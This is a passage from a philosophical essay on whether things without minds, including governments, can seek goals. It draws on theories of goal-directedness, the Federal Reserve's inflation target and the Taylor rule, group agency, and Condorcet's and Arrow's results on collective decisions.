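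The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that goal seeking requires a program. *The Idea of Teleology* (Mayr 1992) defines a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. Most insect instincts seem to be closed programs, with complete instructions in the DNA. Other programs are open, so experience can add to them. A gosling's program makes it follow a parent, but the gosling has to learn whom to follow. Mayr thought that feedback helps make behaviour more precise but does not make it goal-directed.

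This account doesn't appeal to minds either, and Mayr deliberately avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when writing about plants and animals. It excludes the marble, because natural laws bring the marble to rest without any instructions. Mayr said the same of a river that reaches the sea, which in his terms has an endpoint but no goal. Thermostats presumably don't qualify either, since he had come to think that human artefacts were only analogous to truly goal-directed things. But his definition of a program contains the word "goal", so the account is circular unless we can recognise a program without first knowing its goal.

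One of Nagel's objections, reported in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012), was that a program controls the knee-jerk reflex, yet the reflex is not persistent and so not goal-directed. Mayr saw no reason why reflexes shouldn't count as goal-directed. An eyelid closes when something approaches the eye, and that seems to be the purpose of the reflex. He suspected that the knee jerk was a by-product of certain nerves, as irrelevant as the sound of the heart is to its working. Nagel also thought that Mayr had not properly separated programmed processes from automatic ones such as radioactive decay. Mayr answered that every piece of uranium decays according to the same laws, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique. He added that if predictability were enough, a falling stone that killed someone in the mountains would count as programmed to kill.

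Nagel's main objection was that we can't observe these programs. He argued that we judge whether a process is goal-directed by watching it, so the definition should refer to what we can see. Suppes found this convincing in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*. Okasha is not convinced, because the objection confuses what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Doctors diagnosed measles from the rash long before anyone knew about the virus, but measles is still an infection with that virus.

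Okasha is surely right about this, and Mayr himself wrote that biologists infer the program from the behaviour. But Okasha rejects Mayr's account for a different reason. Genes respond to their surroundings, and their activity often depends on outside triggers, so the idea that they contain a program controlling the whole process is at best a metaphor.

### Goals that are never reached

The systems in Nagel's examples all reach their goals, but a system can also fail to reach its goal. A homing missile that chases a decoy misses its target, though the target was still its goal, and a salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up. The salmon is a particular problem for feedback theories because a stream that no longer exists can't send back signals. Lowell Nissen called Braithwaite's and similar theories "trial and success" accounts because they let us identify a system's goal only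 if systems of that kind have reached it before.

If we drop the requirement of success, it is hard to say what the goal is. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also that it is after a bird or a bowl of cream. Tugby's example is his baby son, who cried at night while both parents slept through it. He may have wanted milk, or to play, or a cuddle. Ordinarily we would say that there is an answer and we just don't know it. But if goals consist only in patterns of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three, it is unclear what could make one answer correct.

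The obvious fix is to say that the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse appeared, the cat would have caught it, overcoming obstacles if necessary. Tugby shows that this definition has the same problem as attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, by what a thing would do.

Suppose that just as the mouse appears, the cat's owner puts down some salmon, and the cat loses interest in the mouse. Then the cat would not have caught the mouse, so the definition implies that it wasn't trying to. C. B. Martin had described a similar case, in which a live wire is connected to a machine that cuts off the power the instant anything touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone touched it with a conductor.

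To exclude such cases, one can follow David Lewis's treatment of dispositions and require the cat to keep the relevant physical and psychological properties long enough to catch the mouse. This deals with the salmon, which changes the cat. But interference can also come from outside and leave the animal unchanged. Suppose a bird of prey is trying to kill, but its victims cast strange shadows where it hunts, and these confuse it so that it only ever wounds them. The definition implies that the bird isn't trying to kill and, since it reliably wounds its victims, that it is trying to wound. The definition can also attribute goals that the animal doesn't have. The cat at the mousehole would have pursued a bowl of cream just as persistently if one had appeared, so it counts as seeking cream.

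Woodfield considered adding the condition that there are no obstacles. But nobody could list every possible obstacle, because there are indefinitely many. If an obstacle is defined as anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition only requires that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it. That is also true of a sofa cushion, which has no goals. One could add that the cat's goal must not change, but then the definition would rely on the idea of a goal, which it was supposed to explain.

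Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that no repair can work, and defenders of the system-property view still have some replies. They could say that the cat only has to catch the mouse in a suitable proportion of the cases where one appears, as David Manley and Ryan Wasserman have proposed for dispositions. A well-timed plate of salmon would then be no objection, because it is rare. (Critics have argued that "suitable" makes this proposal trivial too.) The cream example needs a different reply. If the mice moved to another hole and the cat could smell them there, it would presumably crouch at that hole instead. If someone moved the cream from the fridge to the larder, the cat would stay where it was. So where the cat crouches depends on the mice and not on the cream, and this is a fact about behaviour. This reply still needs provisos, such as "could smell them", but it reduces the number of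 candidate goals.

Tugby prefers not to define goals in other terms. On his view, being directed towards a goal may be a *power*, a real property of a complex system that points to a certain outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and the cat can be directed towards mice without ever catching one. This power explains what the cat would do if a mouse appeared. The view has difficulties, and Tugby admits that it may not cover goals that are impossible to achieve. But the power need not be mental. Nagel wanted to define goals without mentioning minds and also to replace all talk of goals with talk of ordinary causes. Even if the replacement is impossible, it doesn't follow that only minds have goals.

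Others have looked for something inside the system that represents the goal. Frederick Adams suggested that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature, which would give the thermostat a goal even if the heater were broken. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything. Our being able to read its dial doesn't mean the thermostat has a representation of its own. If representation requires something like a mind, this account of goal seeking still depends on minds.

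Okasha is more hopeful. Cognitive scientists regularly describe parts of organisms as having representations that involve no conscious thought, and some animals seem to work by comparing an inner representation of a goal with their actual state. But it can be hard to tell from behaviour which animals these are. Portia spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to study the ground before they set off. Experiments show that a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view, rather than a plan, determines which way it goes at each moment. On Nagel's view, the spider is seeking its prey however it manages this, but if seeking requires an inner representation, we can't be sure that it is.

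### Mistakes

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that the common feature of goal-directed activities is that they can go right or wrong. An activity can go wrong by starting too early, stopping too late or having the wrong target. They don't think an activity needs intention or consciousness to go right or wrong, and their main example is blood clotting.

Clotting prevents dangerous blood loss, but the platelets that start it cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries usually expose. Hill and colleagues call such a cue a *marker*. Because platelets respond to the marker rather than the injury, they can make mistakes. The same sequence can appear on a fatty plaque in an uninjured artery, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

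Markers also determine when an animal stops eating. Food takes hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that ate until those tissues had enough would eat far too much. Instead, signals such as a stretched stomach end the meal. The animal is therefore not responding directly to its goal, unlike the torpedo, which follows signals from the ship.

Hill and colleagues start from one of Nagel's formulas and add that the system must act accurately, effectively and at the right time. They criticise Mayr for building an explanation into his definition of goal-directedness. Some bird species sing from a genetic program and others learn their songs, and Hill and colleagues think a definition should leave biologists free to find out which species do which.

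This helps explain how goal seeking can fail, since a clot on a plaque can still be directed towards stopping blood loss. It also answers an objection to Nagel from Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy. They argued that Nagel would have to say the immune system's goal in an autoimmune disease is to attack the body's own cells, because it does so persistently. Hill and colleagues reply that the immune system's goal is still to destroy infections, but it has responded to a marker on healthy cells that it can't tell apart from the marker of an infection.

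We can't call a clot on a plaque a mistake unless we already know what clotting is for. Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have survival goals, such as getting food and not bleeding to death. That seems reasonable for clotting, but it doesn't settle whether the cat is seeking mice or cream, since both are food. It also doesn't help with thermostats, which don't have to survive.

Their most promising example may be the zebra finch. A young male learns his father's song by practising it thousands of times, and recordings from his brain show that certain dopamine neurons are more active when his attempt comes closer to that song. The standard for a good attempt seems to be in the bird itself, and researchers can find out what it is without first deciding what the song is for.

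Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, propose that a goal-directed action must be started in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy, and end in a way that makes sense given the goal. The system should move on once it succeeds, and otherwise keep trying or coherently give up. These requirements could help identify what the cat is waiting for. If it drinks the cream and then goes back to the mousehole, it was probably not waiting for cream.

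On their account, success and failure depend on how an organism maintains itself, including the network of habits that make up its behaviour. Cars and thermostats don't maintain themselves in this way. An account like this can explain why an unsuccessful animal has failed, but it excludes the machines that the system-property view was meant to cover.

### One kind of thing?

All this assumes that there is something to define. Okasha doubts that goal-directedness is a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature whether or not anyone finds it useful. Biologists constantly use "function", but outside neuroscience and psychology they rarely call anything goal-directed. The supposed examples are also so mixed that we can't learn how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a limb. And psychologists have found that people see purposes where there are none, starting in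 childhood.

So perhaps a growing tadpole, a courting firefly and an immune system have nothing in common except that they remind us of someone pursuing an aim. Goals would then be something we project onto nature. Okasha thinks this is the right conclusion unless these systems turn out to share something internal, most likely a representation of the goal.

Okasha is not quite fair to suggest that Nagel simply assumed that the distinction between goal-directed and other systems was objective. Suppes quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel called this "at least an open question" and recalled that people once regarded the rising of smoke as goal-directed.

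A mixed group can also be objective. Cyanide and snake venom kill in different ways, and knowing how one works doesn't tell us how the other does, but we don't decide which substances are poisonous. We also don't decide whether a room returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, though it may be up to us where to draw the line between a thermostat and a marble.

Okasha's other point, that people are often less persistent than thermostats, is harder to answer. People get bored, change their minds or give up after one attempt, and we still say they were trying to do something. The reason seems to be that they had the aim in mind, so a definition that mentions only behaviour works worst for the cases everybody accepts as goal seeking. A defender of such a definition can say that someone who gives up quickly is persistent within a narrow range, but that sounds forced.

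It may be better to admit that plasticity and persistence are not *necessary* for seeking a goal and claim only that a high degree of both is *sufficient*. That would refute the premise that only things with minds can seek goals, as long as some mindless thing has a high degree of both. The disagreement is then about particular cases. Nagel would say that the kidneys and muscles are working towards a blood water content of 90 per cent, and a mentalist would reply that they only behave as if they were.

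## Does a definition without minds answer the category objection?

Suppose that a high degree of plasticity and persistence is enough for seeking a goal. A defender of collective goals can then argue:

1. A system seeks an outcome if its organisation makes it reach that outcome from many starting points and despite many disturbances.
2. A system can meet this condition without having a mind.
3. Governments and their parts are organised systems that act on the world.
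4. So a government is not the wrong kind of thing to seek a goal, and to find out whether it seeks a particular one we have to look at what it does.

Most critics will grant premise 3. Velasquez, for example, accepts that corporations do things. Strohmaier's *Organisations as Computing Systems* (2021) describes organisations, including government bodies, as groups structured to process inputs by rules. Its main example is a university sports centre. A student who wants to register a team asks for a form, returns it within a week, attends an introduction to the pool or the court, and brings back a signed sheet. At each step the centre is in one of five states, and its current state and the next piece of paper determine what it does next.

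But the sports centre also shows that an organisation can follow rules without seeking a goal. If a student forgets to return the form, the centre goes back to waiting for the next request. It doesn't remind the student or try another way of getting the team registered.

### A committee with a 2 per cent target

The Federal Reserve (2026) announced in January 2026 that its committee "seeks to achieve maximum employment and inflation at the rate of 2 percent". To check this against the definition, we need some idea of what a bank with such a target would do. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a simple rule:

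r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2

Here r is the interest rate the bank aims for, p is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the country's output is above or below its normal level. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target, and the last 2 is the normal interest rate after subtracting inflation.

If output is normal, y is zero. Inflation of 2 per cent then gives an interest rate of 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4 per cent, and inflation of 4 per cent gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7 per cent.

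| Inflation | Interest rate under the rule | Interest rate minus inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 4% | 7% | 3% |

When inflation rises by 2 points, the interest rate rises by 3. It has to rise by more than inflation because the real cost of a loan depends on the gap between the two. Someone who borrows at 4 per cent while prices rise by 4 per cent pays back only as much buying power as they borrowed. As the gap widens, borrowing costs more, people and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices.

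A bank that follows this rule is plastic with respect to 2 per cent inflation, because it pushes inflation down from 4 and up from 1. The actual committee also has more than one way to push inflation towards 2 per cent. If prices were falling by 1 per cent a year, the rule would call for an interest rate of −0.5 per cent, which may be lower than the bank can go. In the Federal Reserve's goals statement, the committee commits to using its "full range of tools" in such a case.

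The bank is persistent too. Suppose a war pushes up the price of oil and inflation jumps from 2 to 4 per cent. The bank raises its rate to 7 per cent, lowers it to 5.5 when inflation falls to 3, and returns it to 4 when inflation is back at 2. The correction shrinks along with the error, as it does in the torpedo.

Taylor found that the Federal Reserve's actual interest rate stayed close to the rule from 1987 to 1992, apart from a cut after the stock market crash of 1987. He concluded that the bank had acted "as if" it were following such a rule, though he didn't expect policymakers ever to apply one mechanically. The argument doesn't require anyone on the committee to have had the formula in mind, and for most of those years Taylor had not published it.

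The target has also outlasted members of the committee. According to NAM's *Powell Points to Strong Economy Amid Mixed Signals on Future Rates* (2026), Jerome Powell was still chairman in January 2026, when Stephen Miran and Christopher Waller voted against holding the rate because they wanted a cut. By September, Warsh was chairman and the committee voted unanimously for an increase. In October the two dissenters wanted a further increase. The target remained 2 per cent through these changes.

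### What would count against it

The conclusion is empirical only if some possible behaviour, such as raising interest rates by too little, would show that the bank is not seeking its target. *The Taylor Rule* reports Taylor's finding that before 1979 the committee raised its rate by less than any increase in inflation, and after 1979 by more. Suppose a bank raises its rate by only 0.8 points for each point that inflation rises. If inflation goes from 2 to 4 per cent, the rate goes from 4 to 5.6 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, so borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms when it needs to become more expensive.

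A bank that kept doing this would not look like one that was seeking low inflation. But it might be seeking it badly. Taylor (1999), in *A Historical Analysis of Monetary Policy Rules*, describes the loose policy of the late 1960s and 1970s as a mistake, and thinks that the Federal Reserve changed its rules over the decades as it learned. If the bank gave up its old method because the method wasn't bringing inflation down, that is itself a kind of persistence, though a very slow one. (Calling the policy a mistake doesn't settle the matter, since Taylor means that it departed from rules that would have worked well, whatever the bank was aiming at.)

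The record for 2026 is also open to dispute. In September, the Federal Reserve estimated inflation at about 3.6 per cent and described the job market as in good shape. With output at its normal level, the 1993 rule gives a rate of 3.6 + 0.8 + 2 = 6.4 per cent. The committee raised its rate to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, roughly 2.5 points below the rule's figure.

A defender can reply that Taylor used past inflation only as a stand-in for expected inflation. The committee's median forecast for inflation in 2027 was 2.3 per cent. With that figure, Taylor's rule gives 2.3 + 0.15 + 2 = 4.45 per cent, only about half a point above the rate the committee chose. This defence is reasonable for a year or two, but inflation had already been above the target for close to six years. If the committee keeps forecasting a fall in inflation that doesn't happen, and still leaves the rate where it is, the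 better hypothesis will be that it is content with 3 per cent.

A central bank may also be seeking a different inflation rate from the one people assume. Shapiro and Wilson (2022), in *Taking the Fed at its Word*, estimated the committee's goals from the sentiment that policymakers expressed in internal meetings, without looking at their interest rate decisions. For 2000 to 2011, before the bank announced a target, they found an implicit target of about 1.5 per cent, whereas most people had assumed 2 per cent. They also found that the committee gave a lot of weight to output growth and the stock market. If it regularly cut rates when share prices fell, regardless of inflation, that would be evidence that it was seeking something other than stable prices.

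Other failures are harder to interpret. When inflation is 4 per cent and output is 4 per cent below normal, the rule gives 4 − 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 per cent, only 1 point above inflation. A bank in this position makes borrowing cheaper than usual despite high inflation, but it may just be weighing inflation against unemployment. Majority voting can also make a committee's decisions inconsistent even when each member is consistent.

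### Effects and goals

A well-known saying in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, is that the purpose of a system is what it does. Quality Digest attributes it to Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management. The point is that it's no use saying a system's purpose is to do something it consistently fails to do. This is a good warning against trusting mission statements, such as the Minerals Management Service's.

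Taken literally, though, the saying makes every regular effect a purpose. The Federal Reserve reported in October that credit had tightened for some households and businesses since the September increase. It doesn't follow that the bank's purpose was to make loans harder to get. Beer also thought that a good observer works out a system's purpose from its actions "and thus from the resultant state", but this method gives the wrong answer when a system fails. If a missile chases and destroys a decoy, the observer would wrongly conclude that its purpose was to destroy the decoy.

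Persistence offers a way to tell a system's goals from its effects. If inflation fell to 2 per cent while credit stayed cheap, a committee that wanted tight credit would raise rates again, but one that wanted low inflation would have no reason to. If instead credit tightened and inflation stayed at 4 per cent, only the committee that wanted low inflation would have reason to keep acting. Beer's saying is much more plausible if "what it does" includes what the system would do when it meets an obstacle.

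### Has the word changed its meaning?

A critic can object that the argument succeeds only by redefining "seek". If we define "thirsty" as "short of water", a dry field is thirsty, but that won't persuade anyone who doubted that fields get thirsty.

Some writers simply choose a definition that allows organisations to have goals. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, a paper about whose goals AI systems should serve, use what they call a "shallow definition", which counts something as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A government qualifies because we can describe it as pursuing the safety and well-being of its citizens. A robot may qualify while it is running but not when somebody recycles it for scrap. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, also allow that a corporation can "want" to maximise shareholder value without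 being conscious. They add that we can infer goals that nobody has stated. For example, the field of mathematics never decided to pursue mathematical truths, but an observer can see that it does.

Velasquez could accept both definitions without changing his position, since he already allows that people describe corporations *as if* they had intentions. To answer him, a defender needs to show that people were already using "seek" in a sense that doesn't require a mind.

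There is some evidence that they were. English speakers call a missile heat-seeking without suspecting it of having desires. An investor uses the sentence about the central bank to predict interest rates, and Woessner used the committee's pledge to criticise its decision. If they learned that the committee has no inner life, the investor would have no reason to change the prediction, and Woessner would have no reason to withdraw the criticism. The discovery would matter if they had been talking about a friend who was seeking forgiveness.

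"Seek" probably has a richer sense and a thinner one. The critic may well be right that governments seek nothing in the richer sense, but most of what people say about central banks seems to require only the thinner one. "The state wants security" is harder to defend this way, because "want" is more closely tied to desire.

### Borrowed goals

The critic might instead accept the definition but say that the goal belongs to someone else. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but the householder chose that temperature. Perhaps the committee's goal likewise belongs to the officials or to the law.

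The law leaves the committee much to decide. According to the Cato Institute, Congress set the Federal Reserve's objectives in 1977, and the committee took thirty-four years to turn them into a public strategy with a numerical inflation target. It declined to set a number for unemployment. The Federal Reserve's current statement explains that monetary policy is the main influence on inflation over the longer run, whereas maximum employment depends largely on other factors and nobody can measure it directly. Chin and colleagues deny that a thermostat sets its own goals, because a person chooses the temperature. By that standard, the committee has a stronger claim than a thermostat to setting its own goals, since it chose the 2 per cent inflation target itself.

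In any case, a collective can adopt a goal that was set from outside, as a child can adopt a parent's.

It is less clear whether the goal belongs to the officials. Lewis-Martin argues in *The Normativity of Group Agents* that the norms a group acts on come from its organisational structure, not from particular people's ideas or from written statements. Groups keep their organisation while replacing their members, much as organisms keep theirs while constantly replacing the matter they are made of. We can change a group's behaviour by replacing one person if that person dictates it, but we may have to change the structure if the structure is responsible.

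The Federal Reserve kept its target when it replaced its chairman, which suggests that the structure is responsible. But Lewis-Martin's account doesn't fit this case very well. On that account, a group's basic norms are whatever it needs to stay in existence, and the Federal Reserve has survived nearly six years of missing its target. The 2 per cent target would have to be an extra norm, one that a group can adopt without threatening its survival, like a fast food chain closing on Sundays because its founders are religious. Lewis-Martin traces such norms to the people who make up the group, which is more or less what the critic was saying.

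The target may also have survived only because each new member already agreed with it. Anyone who holds the shorthand view will probably prefer this explanation. But even if it is correct, the sentence "The committee seeks 2 per cent inflation" can still be true, as it can on Quinton's view.

### Markets and traffic jams

Some large systems other than governments also keep returning to the same state. After a bad harvest, the price of wheat rises, some buyers switch to rice, farmers sow more wheat, and the price falls again. A traffic jam can persist after every car originally in it has left, because new cars join at the back. If the definition implies that markets and traffic jams seek goals, the critic will say that it does not define seeking.

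The traffic jam is not much of a problem for the definition, because it has hardly any persistence. It lasts only while enough cars keep arriving, and when cars stop arriving, nothing in the jam brings in more.

Markets are harder to exclude. Taylor, in his history of American interest rates, describes how they behaved under the gold standard. If American prices rose faster than foreign ones, American goods sold less well abroad and the country ran a trade deficit. Gold flowed out to pay for it, which reduced the money supply, raised interest rates and put downward pressure on inflation. Taylor points out that interest rates would respond like this "with or without a central bank". An equation of the same form as the 1993 rule can therefore describe a country in which nobody sets interest rates, so even a perfect fit between the rule and a country's interest rates doesn't show that anything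 was aiming at stable prices.

Strohmaier faces a similar problem, because some philosophers think that every physical object computes something. If rocks compute, it is not very interesting that organisations do. Strohmaier answers that a computing system must have computing as its function, as a laptop does and a rock doesn't. A defender of collective goals could likewise require that the system's function be to bring about the outcome. This would exclude the wheat market, assuming that nobody set it up to keep wheat at a certain price. But defining "function" without mentioning goals is nearly as hard as defining "seek".

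A better test may be whether someone could change the target and leave everything else in place. The committee could adopt a target of 3 per cent next January, and the same staff, forecasts and votes would start to push inflation towards 3. A householder can change a thermostat's target by turning the dial. The wheat market has no separate setting, so to change the price at which it settles, someone would have to change how much wheat people want or how much it costs to grow. Similarly, the marble will settle somewhere else only if someone tilts or reshapes the bowl.

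This test groups the committee with the thermostat, which won't satisfy a critic who thinks thermostats don't seek anything either. But that critic can no longer complain that the definition treats a central bank like a marble. If a few markets do pass the test, that would be odd, but it wouldn't be a reason to exclude governments.

### Reasons instead of minds

Silver's defense of group action doesn't depend on any view about thermostats. Silver keeps most of the standard causal account of action but replaces the mental events that cause an action with internal ones. On this account, something a group does is an action if events inside the group cause it in the right way and either are the group's reasons or make the group responsive to those reasons, whether or not those events are mental states of the group.

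In a person, it seems only mental states can play this part, but a group's members can play it for the group. When Amazon bought the grocery chain Whole Foods, analysts looked for companies that fitted Amazon's strategy, directors judged the proposal by that strategy, and other employees carried out the purchase. Some of them may have cared only about their pay. If the analysts had found that the purchase made sense only below a certain price, and the owners had demanded more, Amazon would not have bought Whole Foods. So the purchase was sensitive to reasons for and against it, much as a person's would be.

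The Federal Reserve's interest rate increase in September 2026 fits this account well. Warsh said in the press statement that the committee had to be confident that inflation was moving to its objective "clearly and at sufficient speed". In July most members preferred to wait for more information. By September they judged that inflation had not met this standard, and the committee raised the rate. It presumably would not have done so if the summer's figures had been better.

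Silver could have relied on functionalism, which would allow groups to have beliefs and desires of their own, but gives several reasons not to. People who deny that groups act tend to reject functionalism already, because they think that having a mind takes more than playing the right causal role. In one of the best-known arguments against functionalism, Ned Block imagined the citizens of China interacting in the same pattern as the neurons in a brain, and many people find it hard to believe that the nation would then feel pain. To accept group action on functionalist grounds, people who deny that groups act would have to accept functionalism in the case where they find it least plausible.

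Even if functionalism is true, a defender still has to show that groups have states with the right causal roles, and opponents may suspect that the argument for this is vague. Many of us are also more confident that groups act than that functionalism is true. If so, it would be a mistake to make the claim that groups act depend on functionalism.

Silver admits that this looks like replacing one kind of functionalism with another, because whatever responds to reasons in a group is now enough. But Block's example has no obvious counterpart here. The nation in it could perhaps do everything a person in pain does and still feel nothing, but acting for a reason doesn't have to feel like anything.

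A critic can still ask what makes these reasons the *group's* reasons. Amazon's employees took the strategy into account, so perhaps there were only employees, acting for reasons that concerned Amazon. Silver imagines a firm in which a computer program takes in the firm's market position, works out the best strategy and issues instructions. The employees carry them out, but their minds no longer connect the firm's behaviour to its reasons, and the firm still seems to act. The example shows that this connection doesn't have to be made in anyone's head. But it probably won't persuade someone who doubts that firms have reasons, because they can doubt that this firm has them too.

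This account is stricter than Nagel's. It excludes marbles, and Silver suspects that it excludes termites, which react to their surroundings but probably don't represent how their behaviour bears on their goals. In practice it also relies on minds, since people are the ones who respond to the reasons, except in cases like the computer program. It therefore gives the defender a way for a group to act without a mind of its own, but doesn't show that something can act without relying on minds at all. If the group acts because doing so will bring about some outcome, it is hard to deny that the group is seeking that outcome.

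### What doesn't follow

Neither argument shows that governments have beliefs. A thermostat can be persistent without believing anything, and in Silver's account the beliefs can all belong to the members. Warsh's remark that the committee "believes" more information will help therefore needs some other defence. Silver accepts that, if groups have no mental states, it is strictly false that Amazon bought Whole Foods because it *wanted* to be in the grocery business, though it may be true that Amazon bought it because the purchase fitted its strategy. The same would apply to the claim that a state did something because it wanted security.

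The arguments also do not show that governments intend anything. Bratman has argued that groups can have intentions without having minds, but people can reject his argument while accepting everything above. A definition based on persistence does especially little to support the phrase "had Congress intended", because the Congress that passed the law in 1977 no longer exists and cannot compensate for anything. Hardly anyone who thinks that groups act also thinks that they feel, and holding inflation at 2 per cent is no evidence that a government does.

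Whether we can blame a government depends on what blame requires. Silver notes that some theories, such as John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, require only responsiveness to reasons. Others require consciousness, or the ability to care about morality. Still others require a responsible agent to be able to answer for what it does. Philip Pettit argues that a corporation can do this through a spokesperson, who commits the corporation to something instead of just reporting what its members think.

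In the Federal Reserve's September statement, Warsh, who had submitted no forecast, read out a summary of the other members' forecasts and promised price stability on the committee's behalf. If inflation is still 3.6 per cent in 2028, people can fairly say that the committee has not done what its chairman said it would. Whether they can blame the committee, or only the people who voted, depends on which of these theories is right.

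## Can consistent members make a consistent collective?

An observer has to look at a committee's decisions to find out what it is seeking, and most committees decide by voting. But the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785 that votes can produce inconsistent decisions even when each voter's own views are consistent.

Suppose three ministers have some spare money and can spend it on hospitals, a tax cut or defence. They rank the options like this:

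| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | hospitals | tax cut | defence |
| Ben | tax cut | defence | hospitals |
| Cleo | defence | hospitals | tax cut |

If they vote on two options at a time, hospitals beat the tax cut by 2 to 1, because Ada and Cleo both prefer hospitals. The tax cut beats defence with the votes of Ada and Ben. But defence beats hospitals with the votes of Ben and Cleo, so the cabinet's preferences form a circle, called a *Condorcet cycle*. No option beats each of the others in a two-way vote, so there is no *Condorcet winner*. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number it assigned to hospitals would have to be higher than itself.

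A real cabinet would probably hold two votes and stop. If it starts with hospitals against the tax cut, hospitals win and then lose to defence. If it starts with the tax cut against defence, hospitals win in the end, and if it starts with defence against hospitals, the tax cut does. The option left out of the first vote wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. In the first case, an observer who saw only the final vote might conclude that the cabinet was determined to spend more on defence, even though a different first vote would have led to a different result.

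### Arrow's theorem

Hardly anyone took this up for more than a century. The Public Choice Society (2024) describes how the economist Duncan Black looked for earlier work and found only Condorcet's and that of Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll. Majority voting can turn consistent rankings into an inconsistent one, and Kenneth Arrow then asked, more generally, whether some other procedure could always avoid this.

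Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no procedure can meet five conditions at once. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, sets them out roughly as follows:

- *Ordering*: the procedure ranks all the options, and the ranking is consistent. If it puts hospitals above the tax cut and the tax cut above defence, it puts hospitals above defence.
- *Unrestricted domain*: it works whatever rankings people have.
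- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *No dictator*: there is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever everybody else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the collective ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Independence is the least obvious of these. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example of a procedure that violates it. Suppose 60 voters rank A above B above C, and 40 rank B above C above A. Under a Borda count, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. A gets 120 points and B gets 60 + 80 = 140, so B wins. But if C drops out and each voter gives 1 point to whichever of A and B they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed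 their mind about A and B.

One way to prove the theorem, which Denis also uses, is to look at groups that can get their way against everyone else. Suppose a group gets hospitals ranked above the tax cut although everyone outside it prefers the tax cut. Now let the members all rank hospitals above the tax cut above defence, while everyone else puts the tax cut above both of the others. The collective ranking has hospitals above the tax cut, because the group gets its way, and the tax cut above defence, because everyone agrees on that, so it must have hospitals above defence. But the outsiders could have ranked hospitals and defence either way, so by independence the group gets hospitals ranked above defence whatever the outsiders think. By similar steps, a group that can get its way on one pair of options against all opposition can get its way on every pair.

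The next step is to show that any such group contains a smaller one. Everybody taken together gets their way, by unanimity. Split any group of two or more that gets its way into two parts. Give one part Ada's ranking and the other part Cleo's, and give everyone outside the group Ben's. Both parts prefer hospitals to the tax cut, so the collective does too. Then there are two possibilities:

1. The collective ranks defence above the tax cut. Only the people with Cleo's ranking want that, so they have got their way against everyone else.
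2. The collective ranks the tax cut at least as high as defence. Then it must rank hospitals above defence. Only the people with Ada's ranking want that, so they have got their way against everyone else.

Either way, a smaller group can get its way on everything. We can keep splitting that group until only one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

The proof assigns Condorcet's three rankings to groups instead of single voters, so the two results are closely related. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) reports that D'Antoni, and later Livson and Prokopenko, proved Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox.

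Arrow proved that every procedure breaks one of the conditions for *some* combination of rankings, but not how often such combinations occur. If all three ministers had ranked hospitals first, majority voting would have reflected their agreement. People often take the theorem to show more than it does. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), a blog post by a colleague of James Buchanan, cites Arrow as having proved that there is no such thing as the will of the people.

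### Three judges

The same kind of trouble arises when collectives form views about what is true. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

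| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge reasons correctly, but majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant isn't liable. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The defendant wins if the court decides the case by the votes on liability, but has to pay if it decides by the votes on the contract and the breach.

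The dilemma can also develop slowly. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes against that, and the party has ruled out borrowing, it can't carry out all three policies. A different majority may have supported each one, and perhaps no member supported all three.

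List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns groups of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. It assumes that each member's judgments meet three standards, and asks for collective judgments that meet them too:

- *Completeness*: for every proposition, they accept either it or its negation.
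- *Consistency*: they never accept both.
- *Deductive closure*: they accept whatever follows from the things they accept.

No procedure can guarantee this while also meeting three conditions:

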